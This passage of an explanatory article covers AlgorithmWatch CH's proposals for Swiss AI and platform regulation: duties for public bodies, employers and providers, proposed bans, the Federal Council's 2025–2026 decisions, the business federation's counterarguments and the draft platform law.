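One proposal covers the most powerful systems, large generative models that produce text, images, sound or video. Their providers would have to assess the risks to fundamental rights and democracy, reduce them and publish what they had done. If harm still occurred, they would have to show that they had done enough to prevent it. AlgorithmWatch CH supported this with its own research before the 2023 federal elections, in which chatbots very often gave wrong, misleading or outdated answers to important questions. Because the research tested 2023 chatbots, it is weak evidence about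 current ones.

### Duties for public bodies and employers

The paper's most detailed proposals are duties for public authorities, which are directly bound by fundamental rights. For example, a canton buying software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud would have to set purchase conditions that ensure officials can later explain the results. It would also have to carry out an impact assessment, even if an official made the final decision. A public register would then list the system's purpose, its model, the people responsible and the results of the assessment.

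If the office stopped someone's benefits after a warning from the software, it would have to tell them that an algorithmic system had contributed to the decision. They would also have a right to the reasons for it and to all the information needed to appeal. AlgorithmWatch CH called transparency only the first step towards an effective right of appeal.

The paper doesn't limit impact assessments to systems above a certain level of importance, so even software that allocates parking permits could need one. A short preliminary check could screen out such cases.

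Under the paper's proposals, companies that use recruitment software would have to assess and audit it and train their personnel managers. Employees would get stronger rights to information and a say when their employer introduces algorithms to rate performance or raise productivity. The organisation added that employers must not use staff consultation to pass on responsibility. It also wanted better protection for gig workers, such as Uber drivers, whose work an app assigns and monitors.

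### Where the paper draws red lines

AlgorithmWatch CH described bans as a last resort, for uses that are incompatible with a democratic society. It proposed to ban:

- biometric recognition in publicly accessible spaces, such as identifying passers-by from their faces, whether live or later from recordings
- emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions, for instance to help people with disabilities
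- sorting people by sensitive characteristics on the basis of biometric data
- certain forms of predictive policing that use complex algorithmic systems
- certain forms of social scoring, the rating of people's behaviour, by public or private bodies.

The bans would also cover selling and exporting the technology. Otherwise a Swiss company could supply another country with a system it could not legally sell at home.

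The proposed ban on predictive policing fits badly with the organisation's preference for regulating systems by their effects rather than their techniques. It would cover only complex models, although a simple formula can also misdirect patrols. The reason is probably practical, since a ban on all statistical forecasting would also cover ordinary crime maps, but the paper does not explain the choice.

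### The decision of 12 February 2025

As a first step, AlgorithmWatch CH wanted Switzerland to sign and ratify the AI Convention and then implement it ambitiously. How Switzerland implements it matters a great deal because the treaty binds public authorities but lets each state decide how to address risks from private companies.

The Federal Council ordered a review of the options for regulating AI in November 2023. The legal part, the Federal Office of Justice's *Analyse juridique de base dans le cadre de l’état des lieux* (2024), is 180 pages long. In the overall report, the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and the foreign ministry noted that Switzerland had no general law specifically on AI.

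On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the convention and adapt Swiss law to it. It would otherwise continue to regulate AI sector by sector, with general rules only in a few areas that affect fundamental rights. Voluntary measures, such as agreements within an industry, would supplement the law.

This met the organisation's request on the treaty. Neither the organisation nor the Federal Council wanted a single comprehensive AI act, but they differed on private companies. The Federal Council intended to apply the convention mainly to the state, whereas the 2024 paper included duties for employers, AI providers and platforms. The paper also opposed relying on the goodwill of technology companies.

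In May 2025, AlgorithmWatch CH said rules for decisions about people were only one piece of an overall AI strategy. In an undated Fondation Hirondelle interview, *The concentration of opinion shaping power must be adressed*, Pannatier similarly said AI governance "often lacks a comprehensive vision", though she found it encouraging that the convention deals with human rights and democracy. Besides rules for AI itself, she wanted support for journalism, research and alternative platforms, and action against the concentration of power in a few companies.

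### The case for changing less

Switzerland's main business federation, economiesuisse, welcomed the decision the same day. In its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), Angela Anthamatten and Lukas Federer argued that many Swiss laws were already "KI-ready" (ready for AI) and needed only selective improvements. Like AlgorithmWatch CH, they wanted technology-neutral rules, but they opposed restricting the technology to prevent problems. They argued that the state should respond when a specific gap or abuse appears.

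The disagreement is therefore mainly about timing. Waiting for concrete problems before regulating avoids rules against harms that never occur, and it leaves companies free to experiment. But it works only if someone notices the harm, and the people affected often don't. Compulsory impact assessments are meant to find such problems early, but companies would have to pay for them even when their systems are harmless.

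Anthamatten and Federer also warned that strict or detailed rules could slow innovation and put Swiss companies at a disadvantage, citing the European Union's AI Act as an example. This was thin evidence, because the act's first obligations had applied for only ten days. Their point about trade is stronger. Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to follow its rules anyway, so economiesuisse wanted Swiss law to be compatible with the AI Act without copying it. AlgorithmWatch CH also accepted that Switzerland should examine compatibility with EU law on product safety and liability.

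### Where the AI bill stands

Parliament still had no AI bill before it in December 2026. The Federal Office of Justice had until the end of 2026 to write a preliminary draft, according to *Synthèse de la journée de travail participative du 27 octobre 2025*, the report on a workshop about the convention. The consultation is due in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. Parliament must then consider the bill, so the rules are unlikely to apply before 2028.

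In an update on 28 October 2026, the Federal Council said it would limit general rules to matters such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination, and make other changes as sector-specific as possible. Alongside the binding rules, it plans guidelines and voluntary commitments, as Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) also reported.

OFCOM published two documents with the update. One summarizes current and planned measures in different sectors, based on a survey of all federal offices. The other is a toolkit for associations and companies that want to write their own AI codes. Such codes can take effect sooner than a law and are easier to revise, but a company can generally ignore them without legal consequences.

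The government is also cautious about international rules. In July 2026 the communications minister, Albert Rösti, welcomed international governance of AI as long as it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

### The platform paper of February 2025

Pannatier and Müller's second paper, *Réglementation des plateformes en ligne* (2025), starts with how social media companies earn money. The longer people stay on a platform, the more advertising they see. The company's software therefore ranks posts by how likely a user is to read, like, share or comment on them. This can favour provocative, extreme or deliberately false posts, because people react to them.

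AlgorithmWatch CH acknowledged that nobody can yet say conclusively how much these algorithms influence public opinion. It said this was partly because the platforms allow only limited research and sometimes obstruct it. This uncertainty weakens the case for strict limits on the algorithms, but it is also a reason to give researchers more access.

The paper's first demand is that very influential platforms examine and reduce the risks they pose to fundamental rights, society and democracy, both regularly and before launching a new function. Their risk reports would be public, and independent auditors would check the companies' work. A platform with fewer users could also count as very influential if many politicians, journalists or institutions exchange information there.

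The organisation had seen the weakness of self-assessment in the EU, where the Digital Services Act already requires such reports from the largest platforms. It found the first reports uninformative because they contained old or familiar information and gave the impression that all was well.

The paper calls for researchers, civil-society organisations and journalists to have a legal right to platform data for work in the public interest. They would have to prove their independence and comply with data protection law, and an independent body would ideally handle their requests. Platforms could not refuse by citing business secrets or their terms of use. They would have to allow searches by image or video as well as by keyword, because keyword searches miss much of what people post on video platforms. The paper also calls for protection for researchers who collect data in other legal ways,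 for example by asking users to donate their data.

The third set of demands concerns moderation, the decisions by which a platform removes posts or blocks accounts. If a platform deleted a user's video of a police operation, for example, it would have to give a reason and offer a simple complaints procedure. If that failed, the user could turn to a conciliation process, and an influential platform would have to justify its decision. Someone who reports a threatening post that the platform leaves online would have the same rights.

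This is meant to protect free speech as well as victims. AlgorithmWatch CH did not want platforms to be liable for illegal posts they didn't know about, since that would encourage them to delete anything doubtful, but it wanted them to act immediately once they learned of illegal content. That duty also puts some pressure on platforms to delete doubtful posts, because deleting a reported post is quicker than checking whether it is legal. The right to complain corrects mistakes only afterwards, when a post about an election or a protest may no longer be relevant.

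The paper also proposes limits on profiling, the use of people's characteristics and behaviour to decide what to show them. Platforms could not target advertising based on sensitive personal data or on the fact that a user is a minor. Every user could choose a feed that does not rely on tracking. The organisation also wanted limits on "dark patterns", design tricks such as endless feeds that keep people online.

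An independent federal authority, funded partly by a levy on the platforms, would enforce the rules. Fines would reflect the companies' large revenues. The paper also proposes a national "observatory of digital media", where researchers, journalists and civil-society groups would track the spread of illegal, false and harmful content.

### The draft platform law

The Federal Council had planned to send a draft platform law to consultation at the end of 2024. In February 2025 it still had not done so, and AlgorithmWatch CH complained of almost a year's delay. The organisation suggested, without offering evidence, that the growing power of the technology companies might be the reason. The consultation opened at the end of October 2025.

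AlgorithmWatch CH, Digitale Gesellschaft, the consumer protection foundation Stiftung für Konsumentenschutz and Opendata.ch responded together on 29 January 2026 in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Gemeinsam für konstruktive digitale Räume*. The statement names no individuals.

The four groups supported the law but thought it incomplete. Their most serious objection was that the draft would require large platforms to assess and report risks from their services, such as risks to public health, but not to reduce them.

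Publishing such a finding would still have some effect, since journalists and politicians could use it against the company. But a company that expects this has a reason to write a vague report, and AlgorithmWatch CH had already criticised vague reports in the EU. On the other hand, a broad duty to reduce risks to public debate could lead platforms to suppress lawful opinions. Parliament could reduce that danger by applying the duty to features such as endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, which a company can change without deleting posts.

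The groups also wanted the law to cover AI tools that companies build into platforms and search engines, such as Grok on X and Google's AI Mode. This matters because a search engine that answers a question directly has more control over what the user reads than one that lists websites. They called for a ban on advertising that uses sensitive data such as religion, health or political views, and on personalised advertising to minors. They also wanted users to be able to choose feeds that are not designed to hold their attention.

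Most of these requests match the 2025 paper, but the joint statement leaves out the observatory, the levy on platforms and the working conditions of content moderators. A short list was probably easier for four organisations to agree on, and it kept attention on changes that the government could still make to its draft.

### AI's use of energy and water

At DINAcon in 2025, Pannatier addressed the resources that AI consumes. According to the programme, people have high hopes that AI will make energy use more efficient, help with the shift to cleaner energy and transport, and speed up research on new materials. These hopes overlook the energy and water that AI uses and the carbon dioxide emissions it causes. The session was to present recent research on these effects and discuss what sustainable AI might look like.

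The two sides of the argument are compatible. If software saves a building 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and uses 200 to run, the net saving is 800, less a share of the energy used to train the model and make the hardware. But these figures are hard to get. In the 2024 paper, AlgorithmWatch CH wrote that there was hardly any information about the energy consumption and emissions of AI systems. It therefore wanted the law to make providers measure and publish the environmental impact of developing and using these systems, and take steps to reduce it.

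The DINAcon session also covered social and economic sustainability. On the social side, the 2024 paper describes people who mine minerals for batteries and processors in terrible conditions, and others, often in the Global South, who label training data for low pay and without permanent jobs. AlgorithmWatch CH wanted technology companies to have binding duties of care towards these workers along the whole supply chain, and those affected to have the right to sue.
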